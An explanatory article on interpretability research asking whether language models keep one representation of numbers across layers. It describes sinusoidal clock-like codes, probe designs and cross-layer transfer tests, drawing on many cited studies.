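# Do language models keep one code for numbers across their layers? How to test it and what it allows

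## What it means for layers to share a code for numbers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It turns each piece into a vector, a list of thousands of values, and passes that vector through a stack of layers, often several dozen. To calculate with a numeral in the text, such as 42, the model must represent the quantity somewhere in those vectors. The layers share a code for numbers if the quantity has the same form at every layer. A later layer can then use the number in the form an earlier layer produced, and a researcher who has learned to read it at one layer can read it at the others. Otherwise, the researcher has to learn to read the number at each layer separately.

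Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test so far in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. They trained probes (small models that read a number off a layer's vectors) on one layer and applied them unchanged to the rest. The probes still worked at nearby and distant layers, except the first and the last. This result doesn't show whether the model itself calculates with what the probes read. The final version, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2026), appeared at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026.

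### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model receives text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. The central study uses models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families, which all have one token for each integer from 0 to 999, so 742 is a single token with a single vector. Other families, including Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2, split 742 into three tokens: 7, 4 and 2.

The difference may affect layers deep inside the model. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small four-layer models on three-digit addition, with the digits in reverse order, and varied whether a model had to produce the sum as one token or digit by digit. They then probed the vectors at the equals sign. In the models that produced one token, the probes could read all three digits of the sum by the last layer. In the models that produced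 single digits, they could read only the digit due next and stayed near chance on the other two at every layer. Small models trained only on addition are an imperfect guide to large ones, though. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 4 12B, which also writes its answers digit by digit, already has information about the second digit while it is producing the first. Whether a finding about whole-number tokens carries over to digit-by-digit models therefore needs to be tested in each model family.

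The first step inside the model is a lookup. A table, the embedding matrix, has one row per token, and the row for 42 is the vector with which 42 enters the model in every sentence. After that come the layers, each with two parts. The attention block moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens to the current one; the feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it, as Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, write out:

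hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ + MLPₗ

The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token after layer ℓ is the hidden state hₗ. An output layer, the unembedding, converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that information added to the stream stays there until some layer actively removes it. A number's embedding could in principle pass through every layer unchanged, so a probe that works at both layer 3 and layer 12 might be reading something that no layer in between has altered. But Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear space in the stream by writing the negative of what is there, and Štefánik and colleagues cite earlier work in which input tokens had a negligible impact on the upper layers. The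 architecture gives reason to expect some persistence, but we have to measure how much there is, and for which numbers and layers.

### A number as a set of angles

A vector could represent the number 7 in many ways, such as a distance along a line, a row of binary digits, or a direction reserved for 7. In the models under study, the dominant form is a sinusoidal code, in which the number sets the phase of several waves with different periods.

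Each wave works like a clock face. On a clock of period 10, each step of one moves the hand by 36 degrees, so 7 sits at 252 degrees, the point with coordinates (cos 252°, sin 252°), or about (−0.31, −0.95). The number 17 lands on the same point after one full turn, so this clock gives only the last digit. A second clock, of period 100, moves 3.6 degrees per step, which puts 7 at 25.2 degrees and 17 at 61.2 degrees. Together the two clocks distinguish all the integers from 0 to 99. But 7 and 107 have the same position on both clocks, so a model that handles numbers up to 999 also needs a slower wave or some component that grows with the number.

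The slow clock alone separates 0 to 99, but the fast clock makes neighboring numbers easier to tell apart. On the slow clock, 7 and 8 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise would blur them, while on the fast clock the gap is ten times as wide. Slow waves give a number's rough size and fast waves its exact value. The arrangement also suits addition, because numbers can be added by adding their angles. On the period-10 clock, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180 degrees. Their sum is 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, and 72 degrees is the position of 2, the last digit of 12.

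In a code of this kind, numbers that are further apart in value can be closer together. If both clocks have a radius of 1, then in the four-dimensional space they span, 7 is 0.62 from both 8 and 17, but 2.02 from 12. In the claims that follow, "geometry" means the full list of these distances.

### Four claims about a shared code

The claim that layers share a code for numbers can mean at least four things, some stronger than others. Researchers can easily claim a stronger one when their evidence supports only a weaker one.

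**Decodability** means that at every layer, some probe trained on that layer can recover the number, including numbers absent from the probe's training data. The probe must work on unseen numbers because a hidden state has thousands of dimensions, enough for a flexible probe to memorise a thousand tokens. The claim is false if there is a layer where no reasonable probe succeeds, but in practice it is hard to tell whether a failure is due to the model or the probe. Earlier work with linear probes had reported low accuracy and concluded that number embeddings were imprecise. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) read the values of these embeddings almost perfectly with a probe built around waves. A probe's accuracy is therefore a lower bound on how accurately the number can be recovered. Decodability also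 doesn't require layers to share a code. It would hold even if layer 5 represented numbers as positions on clock faces and layer 6 as binary digits.

Layers have a **shared geometry** if the distances between numbers stay in the same proportion from layer to layer, in the part of the hidden state that carries the number. A rotation, perhaps with a reflection and one uniform change of scale, then turns the arrangement at one layer into the arrangement at another. The usual test is Procrustes analysis, which finds the best-fitting rotation and measures the remaining misfit. The claim is false if the misfit is large on numbers left out of the fitting, as it would be if one layer had lost the slow clock or enlarged it relative to the fast one. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) reports a positive result for tasks rather than layers, with an average misfit of about 0.010 between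 the subspaces that models use for numbers in different tasks, where 0 is a perfect match.

**Shared coordinates** means that the number lies along the same directions of the residual stream at each layer, so one fixed probe fits all of them. This is a stronger condition than shared geometry. Suppose layer 12 has the same period-10 clock as layer 5, but rotated by 72 degrees. The distances between digits are unchanged, but 7 is now at 324 degrees, where a probe trained at layer 5 decodes it as 9. The probe's readings for all the other digits are also shifted by two, modulo 10. Or layer 12 might have the clock without the rotation but in a different pair of dimensions, and the old probe's output would be noise. The claim of shared coordinates is false when a probe from one layer fails at another layer where a freshly trained probe succeeds.

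Juan and colleagues showed that number codes within a single model can have similar structure but different coordinates. They had Gemma 4 12B do the same sums from text and from images. For each condition, they searched one late layer for a small set of directions along which swapping the values of two prompts also swaps the model's answers. For the same operation, directions learned from one input format recovered 53.2% of the effect when reused on the other, and 91.4% after a fitted rotation and rescaling. This study compared input formats, not layers, but the same reasoning applies to layers. Common similarity measures, such as representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA), give identical scores whether two codes have the same coordinates or differ by a rotation, so they cannot establish shared coordinates in either case.

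A code is interchangeable if one fixed probe can read it at different layers. The term applies only to the directions the probe reads. The rest of the hidden state may change from layer to layer, and most of it presumably does.

**Use.** Later layers take the number from those coordinates when they compute. This claim is refuted if a researcher replaces the value in those coordinates with the value for another number and the output does not change as predicted. Use needs a separate test because a probe can find a representation that the model does not compute with. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, represents the months on a circle, and a probe finds that circle at the word "August" at layer after layer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how the model answers "what month is six months after August?" They found that around layer 18 it adds 6 and 8 to get 14,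 with the same machinery it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six steps round the circle.

Shared coordinates therefore don't imply that the model uses the code. A model also doesn't need shared coordinates to calculate, because each layer has its own weights, and training can fit them to whatever form the number has at that layer. A model whose code rotated slightly at every layer could be just as good at arithmetic as one whose code stayed the same, though it would be harder to study.

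### Where the idea came from

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) first found the clocks in a very small network, a one-layer transformer. They had trained it to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, and they worked out its method from the weights. The embedding matrix turns each input into sines and cosines at a handful of frequencies, five of which matter. The attention and feed-forward blocks use the trigonometric identities for sums of angles to turn these into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. For each candidate answer c, the output layer computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. This cosine is largest when c is correct, and the five waves all peak together only there, so their sum identifies the answer. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance,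 while removing all the others improved it slightly.

Modular addition is circular by definition, so the circles in that network might have come only from the task. Zhou and colleagues found them in models trained on ordinary text. The number embeddings of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, have unusually strong components at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and other pretrained models show similar patterns. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add numbers up to 260, reaching 99.7% accuracy, and then filtered waves out of what the attention and feed-forward blocks add to the stream. Accuracy fell to 27% without the fast waves and to 6% without the slow ones. The errors were consistent with slow waves setting the answer's approximate size and fast waves setting its last digit. Removing the slow waves from the feed-forward blocks put answers off by 10, 50 or 100 but left the last digit right, while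 removing the fast waves from attention put answers off by less than 6. The same architecture trained on addition from scratch developed no such waves and reached 94.4%, which suggests that the waves come from pretraining on text.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, then described the number code of three mid-sized models, GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, as a generalised helix. The helix combines clocks of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line along which the number grows. They wrote the hidden state for a number a as a matrix C times nine functions of a, one for the line and a sine and cosine for each clock. When they replaced the real hidden state with the fitted helix during addition, this restored most of the real state's effect, so the helix captures information the model uses to add.

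None of this settled whether layers share a code. The modular network had only one layer. Kantamneni and Tegmark followed the helix through many layers, but they fitted the matrix C, which fixes the directions in which the clocks lie, separately to each layer. A good fit at every layer means that the same periods are present at every layer, but a clock's dial could still turn or move to other dimensions between layers. Testing for this requires applying the same probe, unchanged, to different layers, as Štefánik and colleagues did.

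### Agreement between models is a different question

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) also report that different models resemble one another, which is easy to confuse with their finding about layers. They use the word "interchangeable" for the representations of different models in the abstract of their October 2025 preprint, and for layers in the body.

The evidence on whether different models share a code for numbers comes from the input embeddings of eight models in the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. Štefánik and colleagues first used RSA, computing for each model how similar every number's vector is to every other's and then comparing these tables between models. For every pair of models, the tables agreed better for numbers than for a random sample of 1,000 other tokens, though some models, especially in the Phi family, were less well aligned. Next they decomposed each model's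 number embeddings into waves, ranked the frequencies by strength, and measured how much the top of the rankings overlapped between models. The top 63 frequencies overlapped perfectly for every pair, but they chose 63 because it is the largest cut-off at which this holds. With cut-offs beyond about 250, random tokens agree better than numbers do.

It is unclear how strongly this supports a common code. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including word embeddings that predate transformers. They found the same peaks in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no model. The peaks also do not guarantee a readable code. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM's embeddings had the stronger peak at period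 10, yet a linear probe could not recover the last digit from them at better than chance. On the transformer's embeddings, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A peak at period 10 shows that the average vector of the numbers ending in 7 differs from the average of those ending in 8, but individual numbers may still scatter so widely around these averages that the groups overlap.

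RSA scores also require some caution. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate how similar pairs of numbers are. The ratings reflected both numerical distance and similar spelling, so 100 and 200 count as close partly because they differ in one character. If embeddings also reflect both, two models could have a high RSA score partly because both encode how numerals are spelled.

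Unreadable peaks are less of a worry for the model families in the central study, since Kadlčík and colleagues could read the values from the embeddings of nearly all the models. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern. Its error rate in addition is still only 0.05%, so a model can evidently add accurately without clocks in its embeddings.

But even perfect agreement between models' input embeddings would not show whether the layers within a model share a code, because an input embedding is the vector before the first layer has acted. Eight models could start from the same arrangement of numbers and each recode it at every layer. Conversely, one model could keep a single code from its second layer to its second-last, even if no other model had that code.

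Comparing separate models also requires a different standard from comparing layers within one model. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no privileged axes. If you rotate it, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. The axes of two separately trained models are therefore unrelated, and one can only test whether some rotation lines them up. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) ran such a test on words in general. For each of 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, it fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to transfer directions for 300 unseen words from one model to the other. In the middle layers, pushing the receiving model along a transferred direction had side effects on other words that correlated at 0.78 with the side effects of pushing it along its own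 direction. This is good agreement, but it depends on fitting a separate rotation for each pair of models.

Two layers of one model, by contrast, add to the same stream, and its axes are the same at layer 5 as at layer 12. So whether the number lies in the same directions at both layers has a definite answer, and we can test it by training a probe at one layer and applying it at the other without refitting.

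## Choosing the probe, the numbers and the texts

Researchers need a probe that works at the layer where they trained it before they move it to another. If it reads only a third of the numbers there, its failure elsewhere could mean that the code has changed, or only that the probe never read the code properly. The choice of probe has already led researchers to opposite conclusions about the same model, Mistral 7B. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2025) concludes that the model holds a number's value as a position along a line, while *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) concludes that the model holds the separate digits and not the value.

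### Probes for size

The simplest probe treats a number as a distance along one direction of the hidden state h. It estimates the value as a·h + b, where a is a learned list of weights and b a constant. Because numbers in text differ by many orders of magnitude, researchers usually have the probe predict the logarithm instead. Zhu and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B to add numbers of two to ten digits. At each layer they chose the a and b that minimise

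Σ (log₂ n − a·h − b)² + λ‖a‖²

where the last term keeps the weights small. The probe's readings correlated strongly with the true numbers at every layer, starting with the first. Yet at no layer did even half of the readings fall within 1% of the true number.

These two results are compatible because the numbers cover a wide range. Their base-2 logarithms span about 30 units, with a standard deviation of nearly 9. A probe that explains 99.9% of this variance still has a typical error of about 0.27 units, which is a factor of 1.2 in the number itself, so its estimate for 742 could be 610 or 900.

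Zhu and colleagues considered two explanations for the imprecision: either the models use a non-linear code that the probe cannot read, or the code itself is imprecise. They also tried a small neural network as a probe, and took its failure to do better as evidence that the code is linear or nearly so. But the network had only about 7,200 training examples, spread over numbers of up to ten digits, and it was not designed to detect waves. Its result is therefore weak evidence against a non-linear code.

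Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, give a clearer example of a probe that misses information the model has. They trained the same kind of log-magnitude probe on seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts that ask which of two numbers is larger. At Mistral 7B's best layer, the median error was 2.3%, or about 17 for the number 742. When the two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the probe's estimates was no better than guessing at picking the larger one. They then trained a second probe, on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, to predict directly which number was larger. It was over 90% accurate overall, and in four of the seven models it did much better than the first probe on close pairs. Those four models must have had more precise information about the numbers than the first probe recovered.

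### Probes for digits

Levy and Geva began with the mistakes that models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. A model that worked with a slightly noisy magnitude should make errors close to the right answer, such as 831 for 833, but 823 or 633 was more typical. Levy and Geva therefore trained a separate probe for each digit. The target for a digit t in base b is a point on a circle:

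circle_b(t) = (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

The probe is a two-row matrix that maps the hidden state to a point in the plane. It is fitted to bring this point as close as possible to the target. To read the digit, one measures the point's angle as a fraction of a full turn and multiplies by b. A three-digit number needs three probes, one for each digit.

They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. In base 10, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the unseen numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from the third up. The figures were 67% and 72% in base 5, and 16% or less in the other small bases. When they placed the whole value on a single circle of 2,000 steps, the probes got at most 1% of the numbers right.

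Noise is a simpler explanation for the failure of the single large circle than Levy and Geva's conclusion that the models represent digits rather than values. One step on that circle is only 0.18 degrees, compared with 36 degrees on a digit circle, so noise far too small to affect the reading of a digit would make the reading of the whole value wrong.

A digit circle is also hard to tell from a clock. On a clock of period 100, the numbers 10 to 19 lie between 36 and 68.4 degrees. If we turn the clock back by 16.2 degrees, they lie between 19.8 and 52.2 degrees, and the nearest digit position for all of them is 36 degrees, the position of the digit 1. The same turn works for every other tens digit. A probe for the tens digit can therefore succeed on a hidden state that contains only a clock of period 100 and no separate tens digit.

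The averages leave out the lowest layers. In the preprint of the same paper, Levy and Geva (2024) show that accuracy is especially low before the third layer. They attribute this to numbers that span several tokens, since the probe reads only the last one. When 1742 enters the model, its last token has no information about the leading 1. Attention has to bring it over from the earlier tokens, which takes a few layers. So the low scores result from where the probe reads and are not evidence that early layers represent numbers differently. Studies that use only single-token numbers avoid this problem.

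Feucht and colleagues fitted the waves directly. For every period from 1 to 150, they trained two probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for the sine and one for the cosine, using sums of numbers below 200. At the last token of the prompt, where the result forms, the waves begin to appear around layer 15, and periods 50 and 100 fit well. Probes of this kind show which waves a layer contains, but they don't combine the waves into a reading of the number.

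### Probes built from waves

Kadlčík and colleagues designed a probe that does combine them. An ordinary classifier learns a separate set of weights for each number and picks the number whose weights best match the vector. It cannot recognise a number that was absent from its training, because it has no weights for it. For input embeddings this rules the ordinary classifier out altogether. Each number has only one embedding, so the only way to test a probe is on numbers it has never seen. The sinusoidal probe gets around this by calculating the weights from the number itself:

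score(n) = (W_out s(n)) · (W_in x)

Here x is the vector to be read, and s(n) is a fixed list of sines and cosines of n at different frequencies. Two learned matrices bring them to the same size: W_in compresses x to 100 dimensions, and W_out maps s(n) to the same 100 dimensions. After training, the formula gives weights for every number, including those left out of training.

Kadlčík and colleagues compared this probe with a linear one, a logarithmic one, and one of the same form that uses the binary digits of n instead of the waves. They ran 20 rounds, each testing on a different twentieth of the numbers. The wave probe was consistently the most accurate. The comparison with the binary probe is the most informative, because the two differ only in the pattern they assume. As a check, the researchers ran the probes on random vectors and on embeddings shuffled among the numbers. Accuracy was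 zero in both cases, so the probe does not find a pattern where none exists.

The assumed wave pattern is also the probe's main weakness, as its poor readings of OLMo 2 32B show. If a layer held numbers precisely but in a form without waves, the probe would recover almost no information about them.

In *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues applied the same probe to hidden states. This was the first version of the central study. The revised version adds a parametric probe, which learns the waves as well:

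score(n) = Σₖ aₖ · sin(φₖ + fₖn) · (wₖ · x)

For each wave k, the probe learns four things:

- The direction wₖ is a list of weights as long as the hidden state. The product wₖ · x is a single value, which measures how far the hidden state x extends in that direction.
- The frequency fₖ is the angle by which the wave advances when n grows by one. Its period is 2π/fₖ.
- The phase φₖ shifts the wave along the number line.
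- The amplitude aₖ sets how much the wave contributes to the score.

The probe calculates the score for every n from 0 to 999, and the highest score wins.

To see why this works, suppose the hidden state for 7 contains a clock of frequency f. One direction picks out the sine of the clock's angle, sin(7f), and another picks out the cosine. If the probe pairs them with sin(fn) and cos(fn), which are the same wave a quarter-turn apart, the two terms add up to

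sin(7f) sin(fn) + cos(7f) cos(fn) = cos(f(n − 7))

and this is largest at n = 7. With two clocks, of periods 10 and 100, the score is 2 for 7, about 1.81 for both 8 and 17, and −0.05 for 12. More waves make the peak at the right number sharper, and slower ones separate 7 from 107.

Training starts from equal amplitudes of 0.01, random phases, and frequencies spaced evenly between 0 and π/4, so the shortest period at the start is 8. The periods 2, 2.5 and 5 are prominent in number embeddings, but the probe can use them only if training raises some frequencies far enough.

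Štefánik and colleagues add two penalties to the training objective. The first, proportional to the sum of the absolute amplitudes (L1 regularisation), pushes the amplitudes of waves that contribute little towards zero, so the finished probe relies on few waves. The second, proportional to the sum of the squared weights in the directions wₖ (L2 regularisation), discourages large weights. Without it, training could lower the first penalty by shrinking the amplitudes aₖ and enlarging wₖ to match, which would leave every score unchanged. Both penalties made the probe more accurate on unseen numbers.

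With the 500 waves used for natural text and the 2,048 values in a hidden state of Llama 3.2 1B, the probe's directions alone have about a million weights. But the probe is restricted in how it connects those directions to numbers. All thousand numbers share the same 500 amplitudes, phases and frequencies, and the score has to vary with n as a sum of waves. The probe can't adjust its reading of 742 without also changing its readings of other numbers. If a layer placed 742 at an arbitrary point, unrelated to the positions of 741 and 743, the probe couldn't recognise it without training on it. So if the probe correctly reads numbers it wasn't trained on, the layer must arrange numbers in a regular pattern that waves can describe.

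### Why a spectrum is not enough

Looking for the waves directly, without a probe, would be easier, but a peak in the spectrum doesn't guarantee a readable code. Fu and colleagues found this with their LSTM, and they also prove why. Štefánik and colleagues use both methods. For the direct one, they collected hidden states for the numbers 0 to 999 at the middle layer of several models, reduced them to 64 dimensions, and calculated the strength of each frequency. The spectra have a few strong peaks.

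They first group numbers by their remainder after division by a period T. For T = 10, the groups are the numbers that end in 0, in 1, and so on. The power of the spectrum at T and its harmonics equals the number of embeddings times the mean squared distance of the group averages from the overall average, so it depends only on the group averages. If the power is zero, all the groups have the same average, and a linear probe cannot separate them. A large power shows only that the averages differ, because the power does not depend on the scatter within the groups.

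Fu and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial embedding that has only one dimension:

e(n) = A · (n mod 10) + B · ⌊n/10⌋

The second term is B times the number of complete tens in n. Suppose A = 5 and n runs from 0 to 999. With B = 0.03, numbers ending in 7 have positions between 35 and about 38, and those ending in 8 have positions between 40 and about 43, so a linear probe separates them almost perfectly. With B = 31, the positions run from 35 to 3,104 for numbers ending in 7 and from 40 to 3,109 for those ending in 8, and the best linear probe gets about 11% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The power at period 10 is the same in both cases because the group averages are still 5 apart. Every number still has its own position in the second case, so a nonlinear probe could in principle recover the last digit.

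A linear probe's success depends on the distance between the groups relative to the scatter within them, along the best available direction. In the LSTM, this ratio was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer that Fu and colleagues trained on the same text. When they gave the LSTM residual connections, so that each layer adds to its input as in a transformer, its score for the last digit rose from chance to 39, compared with 85 for the transformer. In another experiment, they replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping only how often each number occurs overall. A transformer trained on this text still had the peaks, but its probe scores fell to chance.

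A spectrum can therefore rule out a period, but it can't show that a layer has a usable code. To show that, researchers need to test a probe on numbers it wasn't trained on.

### Which numbers, in which texts

Štefánik and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer of six models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. For each probe, they held out 100 of the thousand single-token numbers. Holding out only sentences would not have been enough, because a number such as 742 could then appear in one recipe during training and in another during testing.

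Their first experiments used bare sums of the form x₁ + x₂, and the probe had to read x₂. On Llama 3.2 1B, the sinusoidal probe was more accurate than the alternatives from earlier work. But a model might treat numbers differently in a sum than in a sentence, so they also assembled about 700,000 passages from eight datasets in four domains: arithmetic, recipes, dates and medical diagnosis codes. Mathematical problems and reasoning questions make up about 84% of the collection, while the dataset of dated legal documents has only 50 entries. Results for "natural" text therefore probably reflect word problems more than any other kind of writing.

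Recipes and dates use a few numbers very often and most numbers hardly ever. To balance the frequencies, Štefánik and colleagues replaced the original numbers with integers drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, so a recipe may call for 742 eggs. This also means the surrounding words carry no information about the number, so the probe cannot predict 350 from a sentence about preheating an oven. However, a model may process absurd quantities differently from plausible ones.

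### Own-layer accuracy

In the first version of the study, own-layer accuracy on natural text was above 70% in all but three cases and above 90% in most. In the revised version, it was above 80% in all but two cases and again above 90% in most. A random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. Most of the low scores come from the first and last layers.

The low scores at the first layer are unlikely to mean that the number is missing there. The study appears to count the embedding as the first layer, since it lists 17 layers for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16. Each number has its own embedding, so the embedding determines the number completely, and no later layer can hold more information about it. If accuracy still rises in the following layers, the code must have become easier for the probe to read. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) describes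 this effect in general terms, with experiments on speech models. It explains that linear probes have limited capacity, so their estimates fall short of the true information and often peak in the middle layers.

There are two plausible reasons why embeddings are harder to read. One is that they spread the number over more waves than the middle layers do, and the penalty on amplitudes makes such a code harder to read. The other is that a probe trained on embeddings has only one vector per number to learn from, while at later layers that vector varies with context, which gives the probe many examples of each number.

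The last layer may really hold less information about the number than earlier layers do. The model uses the hidden state there to predict the next token, which after "742" in a recipe might be "grams", and this prediction may not require the exact quantity. Zhu and colleagues also found noisier readings in the late layers of Llama 2 7B, although their probe was too imprecise to show how much information was lost.

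### Accuracy as a lower bound

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the lower bound exact in terms of mutual information, the amount by which seeing the hidden state h reduces our uncertainty about the number N:

I(N; h) = H(N) − H(N | h) ≥ H(N) − (cross-entropy of the probe)

H(N) is our uncertainty about the number before we see the hidden state h. It is log₂ 1000, or about 9.97 bits, when all thousand numbers are equally likely. H(N | h) is the uncertainty that remains after we see h, even if we use it perfectly. The probe's cross-entropy is the average negative log₂ probability it gives to the correct number, and it cannot be lower than H(N | h). Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(N) therefore gives a lower bound on the information h carries about N, and a better probe brings that bound closer to the true value.

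Accuracy gives a similar guarantee. If a probe reads 90% of the numbers correctly from a hidden state, then by Fano's inequality, which links error rates to information, that state must hold at least 8.5 of the 9.97 bits. The errors on the other 10% could come from the layer, the probe, or both.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* concludes that researchers should prefer the probe that performs best, however complex it is. That is sound advice for measuring how much information a layer holds, but this test is meant to find what form the information takes. A lookup table containing the embeddings of all thousand numbers would identify every number without showing how the embeddings are arranged. A probe limited to waves and tested on unseen numbers may give a looser bound on the amount of information, but a high score would be evidence of a wave-based code.

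### From one kind of text to another

Štefánik and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on one kind of text works on another. Probes trained on natural text were about as accurate on bare sums as on natural text. Probes trained on bare sums did well on other sums but failed on natural text.

The likely reason is that in bare sums almost everything except the numbers stays the same. Because grammar and topic hardly vary in training, a probe can put weight on directions of the hidden state that also respond to them. In a recipe they do vary, and the probe decodes the number incorrectly. Training on varied texts penalises weight on such directions, which is why Štefánik and colleagues compare the variety of contexts to regularisation. They advise training probes on natural text and caution against drawing broad conclusions from purely synthetic prompts.

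Yuchi and colleagues found the same problem with notation. For Mistral 7B, a magnitude probe trained on ordinary decimals explained 56% of the variance when they applied it to numbers in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10². A probe trained on scientific notation explained 34% when applied to decimals. A single probe trained on both notations explained more than 99.8%, so the model did have a direction that worked for both, which training on one notation had failed to find. The mixed probe was still tuned to the format of its prompts. A probe trained on scientific papers had a median error of 19.06% on such papers. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers play many more roles in papers, and that the model may represent these roles in different parts of the hidden state.

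Failed transfer between texts is therefore weak evidence that the code differs, and so is failed transfer between layers. A probe trained on a single layer may depend on a peculiarity of that layer even if all layers share a common direction.

Even with good training data, a probe can misread some numbers. Štefánik and colleagues list as a limitation that their probe has a blind spot at the first item of a series, which for numbers is 0. Kadlčík and colleagues had earlier found that the wave probe misread only four tokens in the embeddings of Llama 3.2 1B: 0, 4, 977 and 999. The probe may misread 0 and 999 because they have neighbours on only one side, so a probe that has not seen them must extrapolate. Another possible reason for the errors on 0 is that the token often appears in text as a label or part of a code, where it has little to do with quantity. In either case, a misread 0 is poor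 evidence that a layer has lost the number, and researchers who use the probe to follow a calculation should separately analyse problems in which 0 is an operand or the result.

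## Testing a probe on layers it was not trained on

Once a probe reads numbers well at the layer it was trained on, researchers can use it to test whether other layers represent them in the same coordinates. Štefánik and colleagues applied probes trained on a single layer to every other layer. They also trained probes on all layers but one and tested them on the layer left out.

### The transfer matrix

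The single-layer test has five steps.

1. Run the texts through the model and record the hidden state of each number's token at every layer.
2. Set some numbers aside. Štefánik and colleagues held out 100 of the thousand.
3. Train a probe on the hidden states of layer i, using only the remaining numbers.
4. Freeze the probe, so that its directions, frequencies, phases and amplitudes no longer change.
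5. Apply it to the held-out numbers at every layer j, and record the share that it reads exactly right. Then return to step 3 with the next layer.

The results form a transfer matrix, where entry M(i, j) is the accuracy at layer j of the probe trained at layer i. The study counts 17 layers in Llama 3.2 1B, so the matrix has 289 entries. The 17 entries on the diagonal give each probe's accuracy at the layer it was trained on, and the other 272 measure transfer between layers.

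Held-out numbers are even more important here than at a single layer. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the vector for 742 at layer 6 resembles the one at layer 5. A probe that had memorised the layer 5 vector would probably decode 742 correctly at layer 6 too, even if the two layers shared no general pattern. It could not do this for a number that was not in its training data.

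A low M(i, j) is evidence against shared coordinates only when M(i, i) and M(j, j) are both high. If M(i, i) is low, the probe did not learn the code at its own layer, and if M(j, j) is low, even a probe trained at layer j cannot read the number there.

M(i, j) and M(j, i) can also differ. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used probes to rank candidate answers by how likely they were to be correct, in a model that sends its hidden states through the same layers four times. A probe from loop 1 scored 0.11 to 0.21 lower at loop 4 than loop 4's own probe, but a probe from loop 4 did about as well at loop 1 as loop 1's own probe. The two loops therefore seem to share a direction, and the loop 1 probe may have put extra weight on something specific to its own loop. Testing only from early to late would have wrongly suggested that the code changed between the loops.

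### Training on every layer but one

The second design guards against this kind of overfitting. Štefánik and colleagues trained a probe on the pooled hidden states of all layers except one, then tested it on the layer they had left out, again with held-out numbers. They repeated this for each layer. If a direction improves the probe's predictions at layer 5 but worsens them at the other fifteen layers in the pool, using it raises the training error. Training therefore favours directions that encode the number at many layers, much as training on varied texts favours directions that encode it in many contexts.

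The second design gives one accuracy per layer, so it cannot show which pairs of layers agree. The transfer matrix can, but its probes are more likely to depend on a peculiarity of one layer.

### What a changed clock does to the reading

It is easiest to see what failed transfer means on a single clock. On the period-10 clock, 7 is at 252 degrees. Suppose that a probe measures the angle and picks the nearest digit. The digits are 36 degrees apart, so it reads 7 at any angle between 234 and 270 degrees. Researchers train this probe at layer 5 and apply it at layer 12, where the clock may have changed in one of several ways:

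| Change at layer 12 | Angle of 7 | Reading | Accuracy over all ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 252° | 7 | 100% |
| The vector is twice as long | 252° | 7 | 100% |
| The clock turns by 10° | 262° | 7 | 100% |
| The clock turns by 25° | 277° | 8 | 0% |
| The clock moves to an orthogonal plane | Noise | Any digit | About 10% |

In all five cases, a probe trained afresh at layer 12 would read every digit correctly. Low transfer can therefore coexist with complete information.

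Rotation of the number code between layers causes no probe errors until it exceeds half the angle between neighbouring numbers. On a clock of period T, neighbours are 360/T degrees apart, so the tolerance is 180/T degrees. This is 18 degrees for period 10 and 1.8 degrees for period 100.

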